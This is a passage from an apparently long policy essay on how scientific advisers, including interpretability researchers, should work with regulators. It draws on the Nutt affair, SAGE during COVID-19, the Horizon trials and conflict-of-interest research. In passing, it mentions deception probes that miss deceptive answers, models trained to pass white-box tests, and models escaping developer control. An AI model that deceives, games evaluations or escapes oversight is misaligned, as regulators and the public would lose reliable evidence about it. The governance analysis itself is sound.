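Seismologists also have long records of past earthquakes, from which they can estimate how often a swarm precedes a large one. Interpretability researchers have no comparable record of deception that arose on its own, but they can get experimental results faster. It took years to find out whether BSE could infect people, while a team with access to a model can change a prompt or suppress a feature and see the results the same day. A regulator can therefore ask for more evidence without necessarily accepting a long delay, which the ministers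 Southwood advised could not do.

The model may also have changed by the time anyone acts on the advice. Southwood's report became misleading because people kept quoting it while new evidence accumulated about the same disease. With AI, a company can release a different model under a similar name, making advice about the earlier one misleading within weeks.

Finally, these cases are famous because the advice went wrong. Correct reassurances don't lead to public inquiries, and few people remember a warning that led to a cheap precaution. Three failures can show how conditions get dropped from advice, but not how often that happens or whether false reassurance or false alarm is more common. Hindsight also makes the missing sentence in Thompson's answer look more important than it could have seemed to the official who drafted it.

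## Where advice ends and decision begins: the Nutt affair and COVID-19

British ministers and scientists agree, at least in principle, that advisers advise and ministers decide. In 2009 a minister dismissed an adviser who kept arguing against the government's decisions after it had made them. In 2020 ministers closed schools and told people to stay at home, and often talked as if scientists had made those decisions. Interpretability researchers who advise a regulator could end up in either position.

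### What David Nutt said

David Nutt, a psychiatrist who studies how drugs affect the brain, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises the government on how to classify illegal drugs. A drug's class sets the maximum penalty. At the time, possession carried up to seven years in prison for a class A drug, five for class B and two for class C, as Nutt (2009) explained in *Estimating drug harms*.

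In 2008 the council recommended leaving cannabis in class C. It had found a probable but weak causal link between cannabis and psychotic illness, and judged cannabis less harmful than the drugs in class B. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, accepted all of the report's 21 recommendations except those on classification, and moved cannabis up to class B. She made clear that this decision was her own, not the council's, by telling Parliament that she had also considered public perception and policing, and that the government should err on the side of caution where the harm was in doubt.

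Nutt returned to the subject in a lecture at King's College London in July 2009, which the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies published that October. He presented a ranking of 20 substances by nine kinds of harm, including physical damage, dependence and the cost to health services. Alcohol came fifth, tobacco ninth, cannabis eleventh and ecstasy eighteenth, although ecstasy was in class A. He also said that cannabis smokers were about 2.6 times as likely as non-smokers to have a psychotic-like experience, whereas tobacco smokers were 20 times as likely to get lung cancer. Those ratios don't show which drug does more harm, because that also depends on how common each illness is. A more useful figure was his council's estimate that preventing one episode of schizophrenia would mean stopping about 5,000 young men from ever using cannabis.

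Some of the lecture went beyond measuring harm. Nutt argued that a drug's class should reflect its relative harm and that using the law to send other messages undermined it. The council had recommended moving ecstasy to class B, and the government had refused. Nutt said there was little doubt that "we, the scientists, won the intellectual argument" in that dispute.

Alan Johnson, who had replaced Smith as home secretary, asked Nutt to step down on 30 October. *The Nutt Case and Its Sequelae* (Rea, 2010) reports that five other members of the council resigned.

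### Whether Nutt had entered politics

In his letter to Nutt, Alan Johnson said he could not have "public confusion between scientific advice and policy", as Times Higher Education's *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* reported. He also argued that nobody could both advise the government and campaign against its policy. The Conservatives' home affairs spokesman, Chris Grayling, supported him, according to The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*. The think tank Civitas, in *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt’s Resignation?* (2009), rejected the complaint that the dismissal had suppressed Nutt's freedom of expression, on the grounds that he had agreed to a code when he became chair.

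The strongest part of this case is that when the chair of a council criticises a policy, listeners may assume that the council does too. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, which hosted the lecture, replied in its *Open letter to the Home Secretary* that Nutt had spoken as a professor at Imperial College and never mentioned that he was the chair. But the published lecture refers to "our third cannabis report" and repeatedly uses "we" for the council, so a listener could reasonably have been unsure whether the views were his own or the council's.

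The complaint about confusion between advice and policy is weaker. The council's report on cannabis and Smith's decision to depart from it were both public. An adviser who says "we recommended class C and the government chose class B" helps people tell advice from policy. The lecture can't have surprised the government much, since Alan Johnson conceded that the Home Office had known about it in advance, according to a Guardian report that Lib Dem Voice quoted in *Alan Johnson rejects Evan Harris’ claim that he misled MPs over Nutt*.

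Nutt accepted that advice and policy were different but said they overlapped, and that scientists had to be able to join the debate where the two met. The Times printed his reply (archived by the Media Awareness Project).

His own ranking shows the overlap, because somebody has to decide how much each of the nine kinds of harm counts before they can be combined into one list. Two people could accept every score and still order the drugs differently if one cared most about deaths and the other about damage to families. Nutt called the choice of nine harms arbitrary and said the team had not yet agreed on weights for them. He suggested that the public and experts could set the weights together, as they had in a two-year consultation on nuclear waste.

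That was a sensible proposal, but it fits badly with his claim that scientists had won the argument over ecstasy. Pharmacology can't determine whether the law should also try to deter people by sending a message. Smith and Nutt could each have claimed that most people agreed with them. In a poll of 1,003 people for the council, 58% wanted cannabis in class A or B, yet 68% wanted a maximum penalty for possession no higher than class C's.

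So Nutt had openly entered politics, but that doesn't show that he deserved to lose his post. If advisers may never criticise policy, the people who know the evidence best have to keep quiet whenever a minister departs from it. A minister needs to be able to work with the chair of a council, but the two could have agreed beforehand on what the chair would say in public about rejected advice.

### What the 2010 Principles promise and ask

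The dismissal led the government to set out what ministers and independent advisers owe each other. Its draft said they should "work together to reach a shared position", which would have made it hard to advise against a policy. After protests from leading scientists, the government dropped that phrase but kept a ban on undermining "mutual trust", as Corbyn (2010) reported in *Don’t undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told*.

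The UK Government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) promise advisers freedom from political interference. Advisers may publish their research, talk to the media, and make their advice public even when it appears to conflict with policy, subject to normal confidentiality. The government should not prejudge advice, nor criticise or reject it before it is published. A minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair first, and the government should explain its decision in public without misrepresenting the evidence.

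In return, advisers should respect the government's democratic mandate to consider factors other than science. They should also say in what capacity they are speaking, which Nutt did only partly.

The promise about prejudging advice addressed a complaint from the government's chief scientific adviser, John Beddington. He had written to Smith in January 2009 because she seemed to have pre-empted the council's report on ecstasy, according to a newspaper article in the Media Awareness Project's archive.

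Under these rules, Nutt could have published his ranking and repeated the council's advice on cannabis. Alan Johnson could still have cited the clause on mutual trust when dismissing him, since the Principles don't define what undermines trust. The clause binds ministers too, so Nutt could have replied that Smith had undermined trust first. Complaints go to the department's chief scientific adviser, and serious ones also go to the government's chief scientific adviser and the science minister. All three work for the government, and none can stop a home secretary from dismissing a chair.

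The Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Report on independent scientific advice to government* (2009) had asked the government to put the Principles in the Ministerial Code. The 2010 edition told ministers to have regard to them. Advisers can cite that provision, but it gives them little protection.

### Who sat on SAGE and who asked the questions

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gives the British government scientific advice during a crisis. It has no permanent members, so in January 2020 the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, chose the first participants with the help of a small secretariat. By February 2022 the group had met 105 times, and more than 350 scientists had contributed, most of them unpaid. These figures come from *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the second report of the former judge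 Heather Hallett's public inquiry into the pandemic.

Vallance admitted the organisers tended to invite scientists they already knew. One participant said modellers from two London universities dominated the modelling subgroup, which made its early advice less robust. Whitty warned that a group with room for every perspective would be too large to debate anything properly. Hallett acknowledged this risk but recommended a register of willing experts, with open calls for applicants, to give organisers more people to choose from.

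Most requests for advice came from officials in the Cabinet Office. Some were too vague to answer, and others asked for more detail than the evidence could support. Officials also didn't clearly state what the government was trying to achieve and what it had ruled out, which the scientists badly needed to know. The modeller John Edmunds told the inquiry that his group was slow to examine lockdowns in early March 2020 because it wasn't clear that "such radical measures were politically acceptable". The scientists were supposed to leave politics to ministers, but they had to guess what ministers would accept, and this delayed work that ministers later needed.

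Advisers also heard little about what happened to their work. Vallance and Whitty took SAGE's conclusions to ministers but did not report the government's private discussions back to the group. This protected the advice from political pressure, but one participant said it often seemed to vanish "into a black hole", and others could not find out which parts had been useful.

### When the public could see the advice

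At first the government published neither SAGE's papers nor the names of the people who wrote them. In previous emergencies, it had waited until the emergency was over before publishing. Vallance pressed for earlier publication, and the first papers appeared on 20 March 2020, three days before the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced the first national lockdown. The government released most participants' names on 4 May and the minutes of all meetings held up to that point on 29 May. After that it usually published minutes and papers within two weeks of a meeting.

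By then David King, a former chief scientific adviser, had set up Independent SAGE, a group of scientists who gave their advice in public. Susan Michie, who joined King's group and also took part in SAGE's work on behaviour, said the new group was formed mainly because SAGE had been secretive at first. King's group could choose its own questions and recommend policies, and in the summer of 2020 it urged the government to aim for "zero Covid". Nutt had similarly founded an independent committee on drugs in 2010.

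An outside group can challenge official advice without permission. But it sees less of the government's data, and the two groups' nearly identical names must have confused some people about which one was advising ministers. Earlier publication would have removed the main reason for starting a rival group, but there would still have been a case for outside critics.

### "Following the science"

Ministers used some version of this phrase at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett concluded that the phrase obscured their responsibility, because it implied that scientists had dictated decisions that also depended on economic, social and practical considerations. It also suggested that there was one settled scientific view.

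Robin Swann, then Northern Ireland's health minister, defended the phrase, telling the inquiry that scientists had offered advice and politicians had then made the decisions. That may well describe what happened in private, but the public couldn't tell that from the phrase. Vallance thought ministers had probably meant to show that they were listening, but agreed that the phrase had merged the advice with the policy. Boris Johnson said he had realised by 28 February 2020 that science could not settle the moral and political dilemmas, but his ministers kept using the phrase.

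When ministers present a decision as the scientists' own, the public may also blame the scientists for it. Many scientists advising on COVID-19 received threats, and Whitty needed police protection for nine months. Hallett wrote that the phrase might have contributed to the abuse, though scientists who appeared on television every week might have attracted some anyway. That autumn the government used worst-case scenarios, which show what could happen without countermeasures, to help argue publicly for a second lockdown. When events turned out differently, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers as if the scenarios had been predictions.

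The division of roles was clearer in September 2020, when SAGE listed a short "circuit breaker" lockdown among the measures ministers should consider immediately, and Boris Johnson decided against it. Yet even the inquiry blurred this division when it wrote, in a passage quoted by the science writer Philip Ball, that Johnson had rejected SAGE's advice "to implement" the lockdown. SAGE's role was to advise on the measures and leave the choice to ministers.

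### What the inquiry concluded about advice

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, covered the years before the pandemic. It found that officials, ministers and experts had wrongly agreed that Britain was well prepared, that preparing for influenza would be enough for any pandemic, and that they didn't need to examine measures such as lockdowns in advance. The report attributed this partly to groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Two witnesses, including the head of the UK Health Security Agency, rejected that explanation.

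The inquiry's evidence on how officials framed questions helps explain the "groupthink". The health department set most of the agenda for its committee on respiratory viruses, and one member said these tasks left no time for the unexpected. Jonathan Van-Tam, who had chaired the committee, thought it should answer only what the department asked. Whitty preferred an "80/20 rule", under which experts would spend about a fifth of their time on matters the government hadn't raised. The inquiry agreed with Whitty and wanted advisers to be "licensed dissidents".

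Oliver Letwin, a former minister, said he could not have overruled the scientists but should have wondered whether they had "asked the right questions". The inquiry also recommended that red teams of outsiders routinely challenge the government's plans and the advice behind them.

The first report called for an end to a "culture of consensus" in planning and for ministers to ask advisers to "tell me about the debate", while the second concluded that SAGE's consensus statements had, on balance, worked well in the emergency. Van-Tam had argued that a prime minister faced with several opinions would ask the chief advisers which to believe, and so depend on one person's view. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse replied that a single view channels ministers towards a particular policy. Hallett wanted SAGE's future minutes to state the group's confidence, explain the main uncertainties and list options.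 The difference between the reports makes sense, because ministers have time to hear a debate before an emergency but may have only hours during one.

The first report found that advice on preparing for a pandemic leaned too heavily on biomedical science and lacked comparable economic and social expertise. This gap persisted during the crisis. In June 2020 officials discussed an economic version of SAGE, but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury had enough expertise. That September a Treasury briefing called a circuit breaker "catastrophic" without analysing the economic cost of not having one. A month later, Boris Johnson was still asking to see "some SERIOUS economic analysis".

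The Treasury's chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, said that nobody could reliably predict the costs when so much was unknown. The epidemiologists also faced great uncertainty, but they published scenarios. Hallett concluded that the Treasury had been too confident in its abilities. She also recommended that governments routinely publish economic and social advice in an emergency, because publishing only the scientific advice made it look as if ministers had considered nothing else.

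### The advisers' defence and the government's reply

The Government Office for Science (2024), which runs SAGE, defended the system in its closing statement to the inquiry. It said that nobody had proposed a convincing alternative and that much of the criticism came from misunderstanding SAGE's role. It denied that seeking consensus required suppressing dissent, and warned against judging early advice by what scientists learned later. It also supported full publication, arguing that ministers needn't feel bound by the science if they understand that it is only one consideration.

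Hallett accepted much of this and found no need for fundamental change. But hindsight can't excuse all of the early advice. Vallance told the inquiry that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could precisely control the size of the first wave with measures short of a lockdown, the BBC reported. Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's former adviser, complained that the inquiry had still understated how much the experts got wrong. If ministers had described their decisions as their own, the public could have judged bad advice and bad decisions separately.

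In March 2026 the government broadly accepted the second report's recommendations. It promised to refresh its existing register of experts, consider open calls for applicants, and improve the terms for people who serve on SAGE by 2027 (UK Government, 2026). It was more cautious about publishing advice, saying that this could sometimes cause harm and that the government of the day should weigh that risk against factors including "public opinion".

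Some advice needs to stay secret, such as details that would help an attacker. Public opinion is a much worse reason to withhold advice, because ministers could cite it to hold back any finding that might alarm people. Officials used the same reasoning to justify much of their reassurance about BSE.

### What interpretability advisers should settle in advance

A regulator and a researcher can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on a few things in writing before the work starts, including who writes the question. If the regulator asks about a company's current model but needs to know about the next one, the researcher should be able to suggest a different question, and the final advice should include both questions. She should also ask which options the regulator has already ruled out. If a ban is one of them, she can state in her advice that the regulator excluded it, so nobody thinks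 she found it unnecessary.

A promise to publish advice should include a date. Two weeks worked for SAGE under great pressure. There are good reasons to withhold the details of a test that companies could train AI models to pass, but the researcher can still publish her conclusion, her confidence in it and the test's error rates. Under the 2010 Principles, officials who require her to sign a non-disclosure agreement should acknowledge it publicly and review it regularly. The Principles don't cover an agreement that a company demands in return for access, so she would need to negotiate the same terms herself.

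The parties should also decide what an adviser may say when the regulator rejects her advice. At a minimum, she should be free to state what she advised, explain why she still holds that view, and correct anyone who misdescribes the evidence. A committee's chair should take more care than other members to separate personal opinions from the committee's. An adviser who wants to campaign against the decision for months would probably do better to leave and join an outside group, where she would not have to keep explaining whom she was speaking for.

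The regulator should be responsible for the risk threshold and set it before seeing the results. Researchers estimate the share of false reports for the hypothetical model Kestrel at 0.25–0.9%. Kestrel would pass if the limit were 1% and fail if it were 0.1%. A limit of 0.5% would fall within the estimated range, so the researchers should recommend more checks.

Someone other than the researchers should estimate the losses from a delay, so that the regulator doesn't repeat the mistake of weighing a number against the word "catastrophic". If she then approves Kestrel, she should say that the researchers estimated the error rate and that she chose the limit.

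## Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or institutional tie that could bias an adviser's judgement, whether or not it does. An honest adviser can have several, so pointing one out isn't an accusation. Written terms can protect an adviser from political pressure, but they can't remove a reason she already had for preferring one answer.

### Why the problem is acute in interpretability

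Companies keep the weights of most of their largest models secret, so the people who best understand how those models work internally are employed by the companies or have accepted their terms. A university that doubts a drug company's trial can buy the drug and run its own trial, but it can't buy the weights of Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders can study models with public weights, though their findings may not hold for the larger models.

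Even when a company gives outsiders access, it can limit how much of their work others see. Anthropic gave METR internal data for a report on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, and the report was published with redactions. A Commons committee asked for the full text. On 4 December Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, saying the redacted material could help other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, requesting a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). AISI depends on voluntary access too, and Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according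 to Ruberry (2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

### Money, careers, access and belief

Equity is the easiest conflict of interest to see. A researcher who owns shares in an AI company may lose money if a regulator blocks its next model. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly about AI, gave up his equity to leave the company. Few people would find it easy to do the same, and an official can't tell what colleagues who kept their shares have decided not to say. Grants, consulting fees and free computing credits create weaker conflicts of the same kind.

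Career interests seldom appear on disclosure forms because they involve no payment. A doctoral student who hopes to join one of the few laboratories with large models has a reason not to embarrass those laboratories. A civil servant who tests models may also hope to work at one.

Depending on a company for access can also create a conflict of interest. A university team might take no money from a company but still need its permission to run the next experiment. If the team tells a regulator that the company's safety tests are poor, it may not get that permission. The team can foresee this, so it can feel pressure even if the company never makes a threat.

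The last kind of conflict is intellectual. Someone who has spent five years on probes will tend to think that probes work, and to explain away the cases where they don't. This bias is hard to declare because it feels like expertise to the person who has it. An adviser who has built her reputation on warnings can also lean towards alarm. People sometimes overcome this bias, as Google DeepMind's team did when it reported the failings of its own sparse autoencoders.

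An adviser may have all four interests at once, and a remedy for one can leave the others in place. For example, selling her shares won't make her less attached to her method.

### Who brings evidence to US agencies

Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies gain control over regulators by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, issued by 10 agencies. They removed very short comments, duplicates and unreadable files, which reduced the 13,698 comments to 2,664. They used a language model to identify citations and checked the results against hand-labelled comments. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for the length of each comment.

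| Commenter | Citations, relative to a business comment of the same length | Share of cited research that was the commenter's own | Share of that own research in preprints |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Business | 1.0 | 15.6% | 64.1% |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.6% | 28.6% |
| Government | 2.2 | 15.6% | 18.5% |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 13.7% | 48.6% |
| University | 2.4 | 40.3% | 38.5% |

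Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, though more than individuals did, and they mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8% of the 3,817 self-citations. Those 38 commenters were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions.

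When businesses cited their own research, 64.1% of it was in preprints, which are papers released before peer review. That figure is based on only 117 citations, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 72%. Preprints are also normal in AI, and made up 41.9% of all the research cited. Still, when a company gives a regulator a preprint about its own model, no peer reviewer has checked the work, and in many cases no one outside the company has been able to.

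These results don't fit the simple view that industry overwhelms officials with evidence. They also suggest that officials should check who produced the evidence in each comment, rather than trusting universities and distrusting companies as a rule. But the results cover only comments, and companies also lobby, testify and meet officials in private. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether any citation changed a rule. They also count university research as the university's even if a company paid for it. And their method detects self-citation better in research articles than on websites, where businesses got most of their sources.

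The study's use of Pielke's roles is less convincing. It treats civil society groups as honest brokers because they cited many kinds of sources, and businesses as issue advocates because they cited few. But an advocate can cite research, laws and government reports that all support one policy, and the data don't record which policies a comment endorsed.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Matt Clifford, who wrote the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was taking a job at Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America, and he planned to keep the ARIA post. According to The Stack, he would join a policy and global affairs team of 70.

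The government had known about Clifford's job at Anthropic for a month. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), said that officials learned of it on 31 July and assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August they agreed that Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and that nothing he learned at ARIA would be used to Anthropic's advantage. ARIA already had a commercial licence with Anthropic. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026) reports that both organisations said he had played no part in discussions about the licence, which ARIA's executives handled with outside lawyers behind an "ethical wall".

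In a letter of 4 September, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect ARIA's independence and commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. Clifford resigned two days later, saying he didn't want the new role to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work (Jones, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

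At the government's request, Clifford stayed until 6 November under stricter terms. ARIA and Anthropic could not agree any partnerships during that time, ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards, and Clifford had to stay out of decisions about the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic. McDonald also asked officials to consider strengthening how the department handles conflicts. Onwurah's question about which conflicts are too serious for recusal was the most useful one for anyone appointing the next adviser, but McDonald's reply gave no example.

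The stricter terms suggest that recusal works best when an interest affects only a few decisions. Much of the research ARIA funds involves AI, so a chair who withdrew from every decision that might benefit Anthropic could have missed much of the job. An Anthropic researcher on a panel that sets white-box testing rules for every company would have the same problem, since each rule would affect either her employer or its competitors.

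### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would examine companies and their models and report any such risk within 72 hours.

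Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, set out the main objections to the bill. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a block might do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. The bill would also override some state AI laws and never let the department set standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Hashim thought the bill better than a rival, the FRONTIER Act, on companies' security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research.

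Anthropic said its draft bill put into legal language proposals it had published in June. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said policymakers had asked what those ideas would look like as a bill, and that the text didn't include everything the company wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Amodei later accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He defended the company's wider record by listing steps that he said had cost it money, such as supporting California's safety law and putting strong biological safeguards on its models.

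A court test may have an honest purpose, because a government could use its power to block models to target companies it dislikes, but it also protects Anthropic. An official can't separate these motives by reading the text, but she can ask whether people with no commercial interest want the same clause, and in this case many safety advocates didn't.

The clause on payment matters most for interpretability researchers. It would let AI companies pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. That rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but an evaluator who finds too many problems may still lose next year's contract. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

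An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports his concern. Factories there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some of 473 factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories went on to pollute less. The researchers made several changes at once, so it's hard to say which had the most effect. Repeating a white-box test would also require the company to give a second team access to the model's internals.

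### The engineer in the Horizon trials

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, on evidence from Horizon, an accounting system that showed money missing from their branches. Fujitsu supplied Horizon, and in several cases the Post Office relied on a Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, for evidence that the system worked properly.

Seema Misra, one of the accused, was tried in 2010. Her own computer expert, Charles McLachlan, didn't have full access to Fujitsu's records and could do little more than suggest what might have gone wrong. English courts also presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The jury convicted Misra of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

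In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had breached an expert's duty to the court by leaving faults he knew about in Horizon out of his evidence. Jenkins told a public inquiry in 2024 that he hadn't understood what that duty required. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021, along with 38 others.

The Post Office had good reason to consult Jenkins, since few people knew the system as well. But it shouldn't have used the supplier's engineer as the authority on whether the supplier's product was reliable, in a trial where the other side couldn't check his answer. A regulator who asks a company's interpretability team whether its deception probe works would be making much the same mistake. She should at least ask for a written list of every failure the team knows about, including failures in other versions of the model, and for the records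 that support it.

A civil case in 2019 went better. The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, could search thousands of Fujitsu's fault records, and he and the Post Office's expert wrote joint statements of what they agreed on and disputed. The judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Pairing a company's expert with an outsider is a promising remedy, provided the outsider sees the same material. For a model, both experts would need to run their own tests on the same activations and report separately before discussing their results. They should also favour different methods, because two experts who both trust probes may miss the same problems, whoever employs them.

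### What sponsorship does to results

The best evidence on whether funding affects findings comes from medicine. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated a review of industry sponsorship for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research. They combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies paid for by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways. Manufacturer-funded studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27% more often and favourable conclusions 34% more often.

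Standard checks of study quality did not explain the gap, so it probably doesn't come from sloppy work. A sponsor can test its drug against a weak competitor, measure an outcome likely to favor the drug, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Some of the gap could also arise without bias, if companies pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising.

Interpretability researchers make similar choices when they pick the layer, the measure and the examples of deception, any of which can change the result. Nobody has done a comparable review of interpretability research, and there may be too few independent studies of the largest models to do one. Regulators could still borrow one of medicine's remedies by requiring companies to register a white-box test before running it and to report the result whatever it is.

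### Disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure is the easiest and most common remedy. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2005) tested it by asking people to estimate the value of jars of coins that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars more closely sent the estimators suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

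Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the people they advised didn't know of their incentive, and about $24 when they had to disclose it. People discounted the suggestions after a disclosure, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than people who had been told nothing. The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the discount, or because they felt that giving a warning left them free to exaggerate.

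Unlike a student guessing at coins, an official can ask another expert, and her adviser has a reputation to protect. Having to disclose a conflict can also lead advisers to avoid it. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found this effect in 2014 when people could choose to avoid the conflict. But an official who reads "the author holds shares in the company" still doesn't know whether to adjust an estimate by one percentage point or 30. A disclosure would help her more if it came with something she could act on, such as the name of a qualified person who disagrees.

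### Who should lose a vote

Divestment removes a financial interest more completely than disclosure does, but it is a heavy demand on someone whose shares may be worth more than her house and who will serve in government for only six months. An employee who sells all her shares also still depends on the company for her salary. A ban on joining a company for a year or two after reviewing its models would do more to address career interests, though it would also deter some people from advising.

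Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied about 15 years of votes by the outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration on drugs. Experts with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted for the drug about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for experts without ties. Experts who also had ties to the company's competitors showed no such tendency. If AI advisers behave the same way, equity in a single laboratory should worry a regulator much more than small grants from several.

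The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which judges whether substances cause cancer, may invite specialists whose conflicts of interest would bar them from membership of a working group. These specialists can answer questions, but they don't draft the assessment of the evidence or take part in the verdict. An AI regulator could treat company researchers in the same way. They would explain how a test works and correct factual errors, then leave before the panel decided what the test showed. Former staff can be witnesses too. Koopman (2026) reports in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* that Coxon's warnings led to an invitation to give evidence to the British parliament.

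A witness who has no vote can still mislead a panel that has no other source of information. The panel needs the power to ask for the underlying data and at least one member who can tell when an answer is incomplete.

### The cost of excluding everyone with ties

The usual objection to strict rules is that they would exclude most of the people worth asking, which is close to true in interpretability. A regulator that rejected everyone with shares in an AI company, or with funding, access or hopes of a job from one, might be left with people who had never examined a frontier model. The EU requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of AI providers, but no such rule can exclude everyone who hopes for a future job with one.

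Excluding advisers with conflicts of interest may also change less than supporters expect. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) found that removing every conflicted FDA adviser would have made most of the votes they studied less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed any majority. However, an AI regulator has far fewer experts to choose from than the FDA, which can draw on thousands of doctors, so a conflicted member could be the only person on a panel who understands the evidence.

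A hypothetical calculation helps to compare bias with ignorance. A regulator wants to know what percentage of deceptive answers a probe misses. A company researcher's estimates typically vary by 5 percentage points around their average, and that average is 5 points too favourable to the company. An outsider without access has no bias, but her estimates vary by 20 points. The average squared error of an estimate is

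bias² + spread²,

which gives 25 + 25 = 50 for the company researcher and 0 + 400 = 400 for the outsider. The regulator would do better to listen to the company researcher, unless the researcher's bias exceeded about 19 points. If outsiders made independent errors, it would take the average of nine of them to beat her.

But the regulator can't observe the bias, and consulting more people from the same company won't remove a bias they share. A better solution is to give the outsider access to the model. If that reduced the spread of her estimates from 20 points to 6, her average squared error would fall to 36, and the regulator would no longer have to choose between an adviser who knew the model and one who had no stake in it.

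## Where advisers should work, and who gives them access

An outsider with access to a model can be both informed and unbiased, but somebody has to grant that access and can often withdraw it. Who that is depends largely on where the adviser works. The four main settings compare roughly like this:

| Setting | Access to model internals | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
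| Government institute | By agreement, or by law where one exists | No company pays it, but it is close to ministers | Days | To ministers and, through them, to Parliament |
| Standing panel | Through the regulator | Rules keep out people with company ties | Weeks or months | To the body that appoints it |
| Outside evaluator or auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on who pays and who can redact | Days to months | Mainly to readers, if it publishes its evidence |
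| Company laboratory | Full | Weak | Hours | To the employer |

### Inside government

AISI's work often reaches ministers quickly. The AI minister's September update to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracting top technical staff despite paying less than companies do. Several other countries' institutes use Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models.

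Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This gave the prime minister an adviser who understood the institute's tests. But someone who holds both posts helps decide what the tests show and what the government should do about them, and outsiders can't easily tell the two kinds of advice apart. Leung has since become the institute's vice-chair, and the government plans to appoint a new prime ministerial adviser, which is a good opportunity to keep the jobs separate.

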